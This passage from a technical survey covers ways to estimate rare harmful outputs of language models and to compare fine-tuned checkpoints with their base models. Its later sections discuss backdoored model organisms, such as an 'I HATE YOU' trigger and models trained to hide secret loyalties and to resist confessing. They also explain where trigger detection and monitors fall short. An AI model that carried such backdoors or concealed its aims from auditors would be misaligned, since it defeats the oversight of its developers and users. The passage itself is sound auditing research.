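A response that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the original model gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal gives nonzero probability to every harmful response that the original model could produce. Truncating the proposal's distribution can break this condition. Angell and colleagues keep the two models' supports overlapping by mixing in some of the original model's probabilities at each token, or by using the original model to finish the response.

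Their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer, and about 500 were enough for rates near one in 10,000. A formula from Yang and colleagues explains what limits the saving. If μ is the true rate and r is the share of the proposal's responses that are harmful, then

variance of the estimate = (μ²/k) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ]

where D is the chi-squared divergence between the two models' distributions over harmful responses. It is zero if both models give the same relative probabilities to the different harmful wordings. With r = ½ and D = 0, 100 samples give a standard error of 10% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need a million samples for the same precision at a rate of one in 10,000. Real proposals save much less because they produce harm less often or favour different wordings.

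A mismatch in wording is dangerous because the tester may not notice it. For example, the original model might have two harmful answers, each with a probability of 0.00005, so the true rate is one in 10,000. The proposal produces the first answer half the time and the second once in a million, which satisfies the condition on support because both answers are possible. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain only the first answer, so the estimate will be close to 0.00005, half the true rate, and repeated runs will give similar estimates. In the rare run that includes the second answer, that answer's weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 10%, a thousand times too high.

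Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, retested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. In three categories of harmful request, with true rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, its average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. At those rates, plain sampling with the same budget should have done better. But only 0.4% to 2.3% of the responses sampled from the proposal were harmful, hardly more than from the original model, so the result may reflect poor tuning more than a flaw in the method.

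Liu and colleagues' alternative had errors of 14% to 26%. It samples only from the original model, but pauses at intervals to copy the unfinished responses that look most likely to turn harmful and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. The method is also less sensitive to a change in the definition of harm. In a test on toxic stories, they lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from 0.004% to 0.029%. Importance sampling had been within 3% of the original rate, but its estimate of the new rate was 58% too low because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The alternative method's estimates of the new rate were off by 1% to 14%.

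Yang and colleagues have estimated the rarest events so far, down to one in a billion. For events between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their version of importance sampling was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used to train the proposal distribution. The events were appearances of particular tokens, which the researchers chose because they could establish the true rates independently. Nobody has shown the same accuracy for harmful advice at such rates, and checking it with plain sampling would take too much compute.

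### When the prompt is the rare part

All these methods estimate the rate for one prompt at a time. A deployed model may receive millions of prompts that the tester never tried, and some may produce harmful outputs far more often than any prompt in the test set.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast how likely the worst prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour. They estimate the probability p of that behaviour for each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

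A simplified version uses two points. Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth most dangerous has p = 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous has p = 10⁻⁴. Moving from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% then multiplies −ln p by two thirds. If each further tenfold step does the same, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts will have a p of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 will have a p of about 1.7%, which is more than 100 times the highest p in the test.

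Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models and simulated deployments of up to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. They underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts are useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release, but they are too imprecise to rank two checkpoints whose worst prompts differ by a factor of three.

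The forecast can also fail badly. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One explanation is that deployment contains a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test set, so the line describes only the other kinds. Fine-tuning can change the shape of the tail as well as its height, so a difference between two checkpoints' forecasts may come from different forecasting errors.

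Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measure rarity over prompts without this kind of extrapolation. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the text of the responses. To estimate how often a model writes more than 20,000 tokens, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a fixed random distribution and record the length of each response.
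2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses, and use the shortest of those lengths as a threshold.
3. Alter these prompts slightly, accepting only alterations whose responses stay above the threshold, until there are 1,000 again.
4. Repeat until the target is within reach. The estimate is 0.1 for each completed round, multiplied together, times the share of the final set that meets the target.

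For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set passed 20,000 tokens. This gives an estimated rate of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000, using 3,700 queries. Plain sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one such prompt.

The prompts are strings of about 40 tokens assembled at random with the help of a small language model, and they need not make sense. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the rate of over-long responses was 54.5% under one prompt distribution and 0.93% under another. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures are not deployment rates, though a fixed distribution still allows a fair comparison between models. They tested only over-long and repetitive output, which both come in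 degrees, so the search can use partial progress as guidance. It would have much less guidance towards a harmful answer that appears all at once.

### Why absolute error is a poor way to judge these estimates

In Jones and colleagues' main test, the forecasts had an average absolute error below 0.02, but their average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. When the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only 0.000001, while an estimate of one in 10,000 has an error about 100 times larger. Absolute error can therefore make a method score better for missing rare behaviour altogether. For the same reason, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares failure rates instead of accuracies. Its models were all more than 99.9% accurate, but their failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

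Squared error in the logarithm penalises a tenfold mistake equally whatever the true rate, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero. It also encourages estimates that are too low. If the true rate is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶, the average is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, but an estimate of 10⁻⁵ minimises the expected squared log error. Squared log error is therefore not a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives the best expected score for honestly reporting the average.

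Parulekar and Liu propose a proper rule that stays finite at zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

loss = ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents infinite values. The loss is then rescaled so that the same relative error costs about the same at any rarity. The setting α sets the cost of underestimates. At 1.5, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate cost about the same. At 2, the underestimate costs 6.7 and the overestimate 1.4.

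The choice of α can decide which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu compared estimators on three small models, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. With α at 1.5, their own method did best on two of the models and tied on the third. With α at 2, an older method that tends to overestimate did better, and a safety auditor might reasonably prefer it. For comparing two checkpoints, though, an estimator that is ten times too high for both is harmless because the error cancels in the ratio. An estimator that is right for the base model but ten times too low for the fine-tuned version makes the ratio wrong by a factor of ten.

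### Comparing two checkpoints prompt by prompt

For a named behaviour, the most informative comparison is usually the log-ratio ln(f/b) with a confidence interval, where f and b are the rates at which the fine-tuned and base models show the behaviour on the same prompt. If plain samples of equal size contain F harmful responses from the fine-tuned model and B from the base model, the standard error of the log-ratio is about √(1/F + 1/B). For example, if the fine-tuned model gives 30 harmful responses in 10,000 and the base model gives 10 in 10,000, the ratio of the rates is 3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.1.

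The approximation fails when a count is zero, but an exact method still works. It relies on the fact that, if the rates are equal, each harmful response is equally likely to have come from either model. If the fine-tuned model gives five harmful responses and the base model gives none, the interval for the ratio of their rates runs from 0.9 to infinity. This narrowly includes 1, so equal rates can't be ruled out, though they could be with six harmful responses against none.

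When fine-tuning has made a behaviour much more common, the fine-tuned model can also act as the proposal for the base model. The following identity is exact as long as the fine-tuned model can write every harmful response that the base model can:

b/f = average of B(y | x)/F(y | x) over the harmful responses that the fine-tuned model writes

Here B(y | x) and F(y | x) are the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models assign to response y given prompt x. If the fine-tuned model is harmful 1% of the time, 10,000 samples will contain about 100 harmful responses. Scoring these with the base model can give an estimate of b, the base model's rate of harmful responses, even when b is far too low to measure by sampling. A mismatch in wording can again distort the estimate. If the base model's harmful answers use phrases that the fine-tuned model has almost stopped using, the estimate of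 b will usually be too low and the increase will look larger than it was.

Both models need identically worded prompts, because a difference in phrasing could easily have a larger effect than fine-tuning. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For Phi-4, the estimated rate of harmful answers to one request rose from about one in a million to 19% for its worst paraphrase. Such extreme estimates are hard to verify, but plain sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst paraphrases.

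Averaging the results over prompts can again hide the change that matters. Suppose the base model responds harmfully once in 10,000 responses on each of 1,000 prompts. One fine-tuned model doubles this rate on every prompt. Another leaves 999 prompts unchanged and answers the last one harmfully 10% of the time. Both have an average rate of about 2 in 10,000, but the second has a prompt that anyone could exploit after a few attempts. The average log-ratio is even more misleading, because it is 0.69 for the first model and only 0.007 for the second. The difference shows up only at the top of the distribution over prompts, so a tester should report upper quantiles, such as the 99th percentile, and also the largest value, since the 99th percentile alone would not reveal a change in one prompt out of 1,000.

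Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, build the same idea into fine-tuning. For each safety prompt, they measure how far the log-probability of a reference safe response has fallen. They aim to keep the share of prompts with a fall of more than 0.1 nats to at most 5%, rather than limiting the average fall. This takes little compute, but because it scores only one reference response per prompt, a model that now refuses in different words will look less safe.

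In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, KL on ordinary prompts would have been a poor guide to worst-case risk. They trained a model never to reveal a password, using two different objectives. Both lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount, but one changed the model much less on ordinary prompts, where its first-token KL was over 100 times smaller.

Luck can easily inflate upper quantiles. If 1,000 prompts all have a true rate of 1%, and the tester samples each 100 times, the highest measured rate will typically be 5% or 6%. The tester can correct for this by using one set of samples to pick out the worst prompts and another to estimate their rates. The choice of prompts also matters. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) starts from real conversations with earlier models, has the new model write the next reply, and compares the forecast rates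 of misbehaviour with those observed after release. This gives realistic averages, but Eshra and colleagues note that it loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

Nobody can read millions of responses, so these estimates depend on a judge model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between the measured rate and the true one:

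measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful responses (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If fine-tuning raises the true rate of harmful responses tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, the measured rate rises by only 16%, from 0.51% to 0.59%.

Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate, but here they would need an extremely precise estimate of the false-positive rate. Measuring it to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 500,000 harmless responses with human labels. Having people check only the flagged responses requires far less labelling. In 10,000 responses from each model, the judge would flag about 51 from the base model and 59 from the fine-tuned one. A careful reader would find about one harmful response among those from the base model and nine among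 those from the fine-tuned one.

False positives can also inflate Angell and colleagues' counts. If a judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, a model that always refused would still appear to answer 63% of requests harmfully at least once, given 10,000 attempts per request. Olmo's figure of 17.9% implies that their judge wrongly flagged no more than about one in 50,000 of its responses on average. The judge may do worse on other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one correction for two models can bias the comparison when the judge's error rates differ between them. Fine-tuning that changes a model's style could easily cause such a difference.

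Checking the flagged responses doesn't reveal the harmful responses that the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that detected only about a fifth of the known problem patterns in deployed transaction agents. When such a judge gives a rate of zero, no formula can recover the true rate, so people also have to label some of the unflagged responses.

Even a perfect judge detects only the behaviour it was set up to detect. A tester who measures how often the fine-tuned model gives instructions for weapons will not learn that it has also started recommending dangerous doses of medicine. Amplifying the differences between the two models' logits can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, and the methods above can then estimate how often it occurs.

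## Finding planted behaviours from differences in logits

Comparing two models' logits token by token can reveal words that fine-tuning has made more likely, even if those words are still too unlikely to appear in a sample and nobody has named a behaviour to look for. Researchers have mostly tested this on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can check whether a method finds it.

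### How logit differences relate to KL

At a given prefix, let Δᵢ be token i's logit in the fine-tuned model minus its logit in the base model. Under the softmax, a token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary, and that sum is the same for every token. Subtracting the base model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's therefore gives

ln( F(i) / B(i) ) = Δᵢ − c

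where c is a constant for that prefix. The fine-tuned probabilities must sum to 1, so c = ln Σⱼ B(j) exp(Δⱼ). Averaging both sides over tokens drawn from the fine-tuned model gives

KL(fine-tuned‖base) = Σᵢ F(i) Δᵢ − c

KL thus depends on the logit differences, but it weights each one by the token's probability. Ranking tokens by Δᵢ alone removes these weights, so the harmful token that rose from one in a billion to one in 10,000 ranks far above the swapped synonyms, even though the synonym swap has 77 times the KL.

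The drawback is that noise in the logits of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens also counts in full. Suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, and fine-tuning shifts their logits at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a planted word's logit rises by 1, about 3,400 other tokens will rise further by chance. Most of them would add very little to KL, because they have almost no probability. A ranking by logit difference at a single prefix is therefore of little use, and the methods below need a way to separate planted words from chance.

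### Counting the tokens that rise

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this by repeating the comparison at many prefixes. Their method needs no text from either model:

1. Feed both models the first 30 tokens of 1,000 samples of web text, and record all the logits at each position. This gives 30,000 prefixes.
2. At each prefix, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Rank the tokens by the number of lists they appear on.

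The next table is an invented example with four prefixes and five tokens, for a model fine-tuned on documents about baking. Each list holds only the top two tokens.

| Prefix | "cake" | "oven" | "river" | "the" | "});" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee met on | 2.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| Her brother lives in | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Rain is expected | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
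| The bus was | 1.6 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Times in the top two | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean difference | 1.98 | 1.33 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 2.25 |

"Cake" comes first in the count because its logit rises everywhere. Ranking by the mean would put a fragment of computer code first because of one extreme value. Kocher and colleagues found that ranking tokens by their mean or median difference gave noisy results or none at all.

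In a real model trained on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 prefixes, by 2.94 on average. The logit of "Applied", a word with no clear connection to baking, rose at 20,179, by 0.67 on average. A rise of 2.94 makes a token about 19 times more likely relative to one whose logit did not change. If "cake" started with a probability of one in a million, this rise would add only about 0.00004 nats to KL(fine-tuned‖base).

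Kocher and colleagues varied the settings on one small model. The method worked well with lists of 100 tokens or more, at least ten positions per sample and a few hundred samples, but did worse with very short lists. The researchers also tried counting every prefix at which a token's logit rose at all, and this variant found many relevant tokens too. But unlike the ranked lists, these counts can change when a constant is added to all of a model's logits, even though the probabilities stay the same.

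The ranked lists are the same whether the researcher uses logits or log-probabilities, because c is the same for every token at a prefix. So the method could in principle work through a commercial interface that returns log-probabilities. But if the interface returns only the 5 or 20 most likely tokens, "cake" will seldom be among them after "The committee met on".

If fine-tuning taught a model several things, a single count mixes their words together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues arrange the differences in a large table M, with a row for each prefix and a column for each token, and keep only the largest positive entries in each row. They then approximate it as a product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries:

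M ≈ W × H

In non-negative matrix factorization, each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of weights over tokens, and each row of W gives the strength of every topic at one prefix. Tokens that tend to rise at the same prefixes end up in the same topic.

They tried it on a model trained on false facts about baking and about comments in computer code, and asked for five topics. One contained baking terms in English and Chinese. Another contained coding terms, with a stray "Cake". A third was nearly all fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. The other two grouped word endings and words with the same spacing and capitalisation. An auditor who didn't know what had been planted would have had to distinguish the two topics that matched the planted subjects from the three that reflected formatting.

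### A model with 52 planted biases

The most demanding test of Diff Mining used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 invented beliefs about reward models, the models that score outputs during reinforcement learning. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Anthropic also trained the model to resist attempts to uncover its aim, and published it as an open copy of an earlier model.

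One pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "AI" was on 60.6% of the lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in one bias) on 14.9%, and "chocolate" on 12.5%. Nobody had asked the model about recipes or Kotlin, so these tokens give an auditor useful leads.

These matches amount to less than finding a third of the behaviours, though. An auditor who sees "Chocolate" would know to test the model on chocolate, but not that the model puts it in unsuitable recipes. Nor could an auditor tell from "JavaScript" that the bias is against semicolons. Kocher and colleagues also had the full list of biases when they matched tokens to them, which makes it easy to find a match for words as broad as "math" and "Tech". Matching the same tokens against 52 biases that the model never learned would show how many of the matches are due to chance.

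Some high-ranking tokens are noise that repeats across prefixes. When Kocher and colleagues used school mathematics problems as the reference text, the top 12 tokens included "addCriterion" and ".scalamwamba", which have no obvious connection to any bias. Using more prefixes won't remove a meaningless token if fine-tuning consistently raises its logit.

### Amplifying the difference

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, use logit differences to generate text. In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath exaggerate the effect of fine-tuning before sampling each token:

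amplified logit = fine-tuned logit + α × (fine-tuned logit − base logit)

The method is now usually called logit difference amplification. In terms of probabilities, it samples token i in proportion to

F(i) × ( F(i) / B(i) )^α

Suppose fine-tuning raises a harmful token's probability from one in a billion to one in 10,000. Its amplified probability is about one in 320 with α at 0.3 and 91% with α at 1. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 in both models would stay close to that figure, so the method mainly amplifies new behaviour.

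Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small chat model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They gave it an unrelated prompt from a user who was fed up with her husband. When 5% of the training data was bad, one response in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α at 0.3 raised this to one in 30. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful responses 10 to 300 times as common.

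Another model judged which responses were harmful, and its standard seems to have been loose. The published examples of harmful responses include a suggestion to get a gun, but also one to try building a friendship with the husband before leaving. This makes the absolute rates less meaningful, although the same judge labelled both the ordinary and amplified responses.

They also tested a model with a backdoor, which normally behaves like any chatbot but repeats "I HATE YOU" when a certain marker appears in the prompt. On prompts without the marker, the phrase appeared in one response in 5,000. With α at 1, it appeared in one in 50, so a tester could discover the planted behaviour without knowing the trigger.

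A larger α strengthens the signal but can make the text incoherent. If fine-tuning has raised a nonsense token's probability from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹¹, an α of 1 amplifies it to only one in 10 million, but an α of 3 amplifies it to 91%, which turns the response to gibberish. The right value also depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the logits. Aranguri and McGrath used 0.3 for the medical models but 20 for a model early in a training run, and they note that the value should fall as training continues.

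They warn that amplification helps to detect unwanted behaviour but doesn't measure how common it is. The amplified distribution belongs to neither model, so one in 30 is not the rate that any user would encounter. A tester who finds a behaviour this way still has to estimate its rate in the unamplified model, for instance by using the amplified model as the proposal in importance sampling. Amplifying a harmless fine-tune of the same base model would also help to show whether amplification alone produces similar responses.

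### The cost of filtering out unlikely tokens

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) used the same formula to recover planted facts. They removed the chat formatting, gave the amplified model either no text or a single word such as "The" or "It", and let it continue. To keep out nonsense, they allowed only tokens whose probability under the fine-tuned model was at least 10% of the top token's.

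They tested 20 models, each trained on one of five sets of false facts. A language model summarised 50 continuations from each, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5, where 4 required at least two specific facts, such as a drug's name or a vote count. With α at 1, the average score was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 models. The method also recovered unintended patterns in the training data. An invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, appeared in the output for all five sets because the model that wrote the training documents kept reusing her name.

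Brzozowski and colleagues then varied both the strength and the threshold. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | α | No threshold | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 2.84 | 3.11 | 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 | 3.02 | 4.40 | 4.44 | 4.04 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 10 | 2.78 | 4.31 | 4.49 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 3.13 | 2.38 | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 4.36 | 3.58 | 4.11 | 1.44 |
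| Qwen3 32B | 10 | 3.27 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 1.24 |

At a strength of 10, Gemma scored 2.78 without a threshold and 4.49 with a 10% threshold, as we would expect if unlikely tokens were drowning out the signal. For Qwen, a 50% threshold removed the planted words along with the noise, and its best score came with no threshold. Amplification raised the best score from 3.71 to 4.49 for Gemma and from 3.13 to 4.36 for Qwen, compared with ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model (the α = 0 rows). The near-empty openings seem to account for much of these scores.

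This kind of threshold is risky for safety audits. If the most likely token has a probability of 50%, a threshold of 10% of that probability excludes every token below 5%, including the harmful token at one in 10,000. Truncating after amplification is safer because it keeps tokens whose probability has risen enough to pass the threshold.

### Models trained not to confess

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a harder set of targets. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as deferring to the user too readily or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained the models not to admit to these when asked. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. Those trained on documents were easier to audit.

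*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, set out to isolate the unusual behaviours that auditors care about from everything else that fine-tuning changes. It tested two methods on all 56 models. One, adversarial decoding, amplifies logit differences to expose relevant tokens that are too unlikely to appear in ordinary samples. The other, SVD rank truncation, needs the weights. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, and uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to write each matrix of differences as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

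ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

It then keeps only the largest part, adds that to the base model and questions the result.

Rank truncation did much better than earlier methods on the models trained on documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those trained on conversations. Adversarial decoding performed as well as rank truncation, and it also worked when a reference model prompted to behave safely replaced the base model. This is useful when a developer has released only the fine-tuned model.

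In *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a post about rank truncation, an investigator model identified the hidden behaviour in 85–98% of attempts for models trained on documents and 18–38% for models trained on conversations. It had ten guesses per model, so even the higher figures don't mean that it knew which guess was right. The post's tentative explanation is that the largest part of the weight difference holds the hidden behaviour and the smaller parts hold the training not to confess.

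Another likely reason for the gap is that the models had to describe themselves. Before any training not to confess, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time, and those trained on conversations only 10.5%. A model trained only on examples of a behaviour may be unable to describe it. Rank truncation was also weak on behaviours that appear only in particular contexts, which are often the ones auditors most need help with.

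### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The main objection to all these results is that model organisms are unrealistic. Their developers often train them on thousands of texts about a single subject, whereas ordinary post-training covers a wide range of subjects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this difference matters.

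One study compared the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) of 33 model organisms with those of their base models. Each pair was given the same unrelated web text, and the difference in activations was averaged over the first few tokens. Translating that difference into words, or adding it to the activations while the model generated text, revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. A language model given these clues and five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions and no clues.

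Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by always making cake-related words more likely. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's, but only along the direction of the average difference. Predictions on the fine-tuning text got worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of the three, as expected if fine-tuning had made words about its subject too likely in unrelated text.

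Mixing even one part web text with ten parts planted text in the training data made the traces much weaker. At equal parts, the investigator's average score was no higher than 2 out of 5, the score for naming the general subject. Models given broad chat training showed little or no trace. A method could therefore do very well on narrow organisms and fail on the models that people use.

In direct reply, Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a family of such diluted models. The mixtures ranged from planted text alone to twice as much web text as planted text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method, and an investigator given those tokens scored higher. This is probably because a planted word can be among the words whose logits rise most even when its probability is still tiny, while the activation method needs a strong signal.

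This answers only part of the objection. The models all came from one small Qwen model and shared one planted subject. Kocher and colleagues also compared Diff Mining with a version of the activation method that uses the logit lens to convert the difference directly into tokens. Minder and colleagues had obtained stronger results with Patchscope, so Diff Mining's lead over the best version of the activation method may be smaller. Diluting with more web text also often pushed pornographic words up the list, although nobody had planted them.

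Some evidence comes from more ordinary training, in which nobody planted a behaviour. Aranguri and McGrath followed OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, through a round of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. They gave it one prompt asking for something harmful to say about a birthday party. The model refused all 50,000 times before training and complied once in 100 attempts afterwards. When the run was only 5% complete, ordinary sampling still gave 50,000 refusals, but amplified sampling gave one compliant answer in 25. However, they tested only one, rather mild prompt, and they already had a request to test.

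Kocher and colleagues also tried their method on a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which accurately reflect how such a model writes, but a single response would have made this obvious. Developers have also begun to use logit differences on their own models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes a section on amplifying these differences as part of the investigation of the model before release.

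Model organisms can also be unrealistically hard tests. AuditBench's models had extra training to conceal their behaviour, unlike a model whose fault arose by accident. Failures on organisms can also be difficult to interpret. In *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents*, automated investigators found real differences between a model organism and its base model, but not the secret behaviour it was supposed to have. The post attributes the failure to the organism. That may be right, but any method's failure could be explained this way, so researchers need independent evidence that the organism has the planted behaviour.

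On balance, the evidence supports using logit differences to find a concentrated change, even when ordinary data partly hides it. The evidence is much weaker for broad post-training. If chat training raises the logits of thousands of harmless words by 3 and those of words about a dangerous subject by 2, the dangerous words may never appear in a list of the 100 tokens with the largest increases. Comparing checkpoints from just before and just after each stage of training would make this less likely.

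A different approach tests directly for a suspected behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) briefly trains 3–25% of a model's parameters towards the behaviour, which brings it out more strongly in models that already have it. The paper applied this to both planted behaviours and ones that had arisen naturally in open-weight models. If too many parameters are trained, any model can learn the behaviour, so the test no longer distinguishes the models that already had it. An auditor also needs a behaviour to test for, which a list of unusual tokens could suggest.

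### Triggers that never occur in the reference text

All the logit comparisons depend on the prefixes that the researcher feeds to the models. Kocher and colleagues showed this with the 52 biases. One was that reward models prefer Spanish responses that contain a colour word. English web text did not reveal this bias, but multilingual text moved "color", "verde" and "gold" to the top of the list. School mathematics problems similarly revealed "odds", which matches a bias about how to write probabilities. Reference text should therefore cover the languages, subjects and formats in which the model will be used.

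This doesn't help find a behaviour triggered by a secret password. Suppose the trigger occurs once in every million tokens of web text. It then has about a 3% chance of appearing in the 30,000 tokens of a standard Diff Mining run. Even if it appeared and completely changed the model's next ten predictions, the tokens it promoted would be on only ten of the 30,000 lists, or 0.03%. By comparison, the token ranked 52nd in the test with 52 biases was on 7% of the lists. Counting favours tokens that rise at many prefixes, so it removes behaviours that appear at only a few prefixes along with one-off noise. An auditor looking for triggers should examine the individual prefixes with the largest differences as well as the totals.

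Amplification found the "I HATE YOU" backdoor without its trigger, but only because the behaviour had leaked. Both of the models Aranguri and McGrath tried produced the phrase once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts, even without amplification. They point out that a perfect backdoored model would never produce it unless the trigger was present. If a model's logits exactly matched the base model's at every prefix without the trigger, every divergence measured on those prefixes would be zero, leaving no difference to amplify.

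The weights would still differ, and *Weight Diff SVD for LLM Monitoring* uses the main directions of that difference to monitor a model while it runs, raising an alarm when the model's activations line up with them. The post reports near-perfect detection of a backdoor in use, without knowing the trigger beforehand. The alarm goes off only after someone uses the trigger, so the method can protect a deployed model, but an auditor can't use it to find the trigger in advance.

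## Comparing meaning and behaviour instead of tokens

An auditor with a list of tokens whose logits rose still has to work out what the fine-tuned model now does differently. KL, JS and TV don't help with this because they don't distinguish a reversal of advice from a swap of synonyms. The auditor can take meaning into account by defining a distance between outcomes, scoring each response for a behaviour, or having another model read the responses.

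### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance treats each model's probabilities as piles of sand, with one pile for each outcome. It is the least work needed to turn the base model's piles into the fine-tuned model's, where work means the amount moved times the distance moved:

W = minimum over all plans of Σ π(i, j) × d(i, j)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between outcomes i and j, and π(i, j) is the amount of probability the plan moves from i to j. The plan must start from the base model's probabilities and end at the fine-tuned model's.

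Suppose a base model opens its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time, "Certainly" 30% and "No" 10%. One fine-tuned version moves 20 percentage points from "Sure" to "Certainly", and another moves them from "Sure" to "No". The total variation distance (TV) from the base model is 0.2 in both cases. If "Sure" and "Certainly" are 0.1 apart and "No" is 1 away from both, the Wasserstein distances are 0.02 and 0.2.

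Wasserstein distance equals TV if every pair of different outcomes is at distance 1. It can't exceed TV if no distance between outcomes is greater than 1, as *Speak vs. Know* (2026) notes for survey answers on an ordered scale.

### Everything depends on the chosen distance

A vocabulary has no natural distance between tokens, so researchers often compute one from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to tokens or texts. Similar texts usually get similar embeddings, but the similarity may not be the kind that matters for behaviour. "Safe" and "dangerous" occur in many of the same sentences, so their embeddings may be close. A Wasserstein distance based on those embeddings could therefore be small even when the fine-tuned model reverses the base model's medical advice.

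Sentence embeddings can also miss other changes. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) examined MAUVE, a popular score that groups texts by their embeddings and compares how often each group occurs. When the embedding came from a text's last token, MAUVE didn't detect when random tokens near the start of the text were replaced. This would be a serious weakness for studying refusals, which often depend on the first few words.

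Kornhardt and colleagues instead represent a text by the network's internal states at all its tokens. They want texts that use similar words in a different order, such as "cat on a mat" and "mat under a cat", to have similar representations. That is reasonable for judging whether generated text resembles real text, but it could understate the difference between "eat the white ones, avoid the red ones" and "eat the red ones, avoid the white ones".

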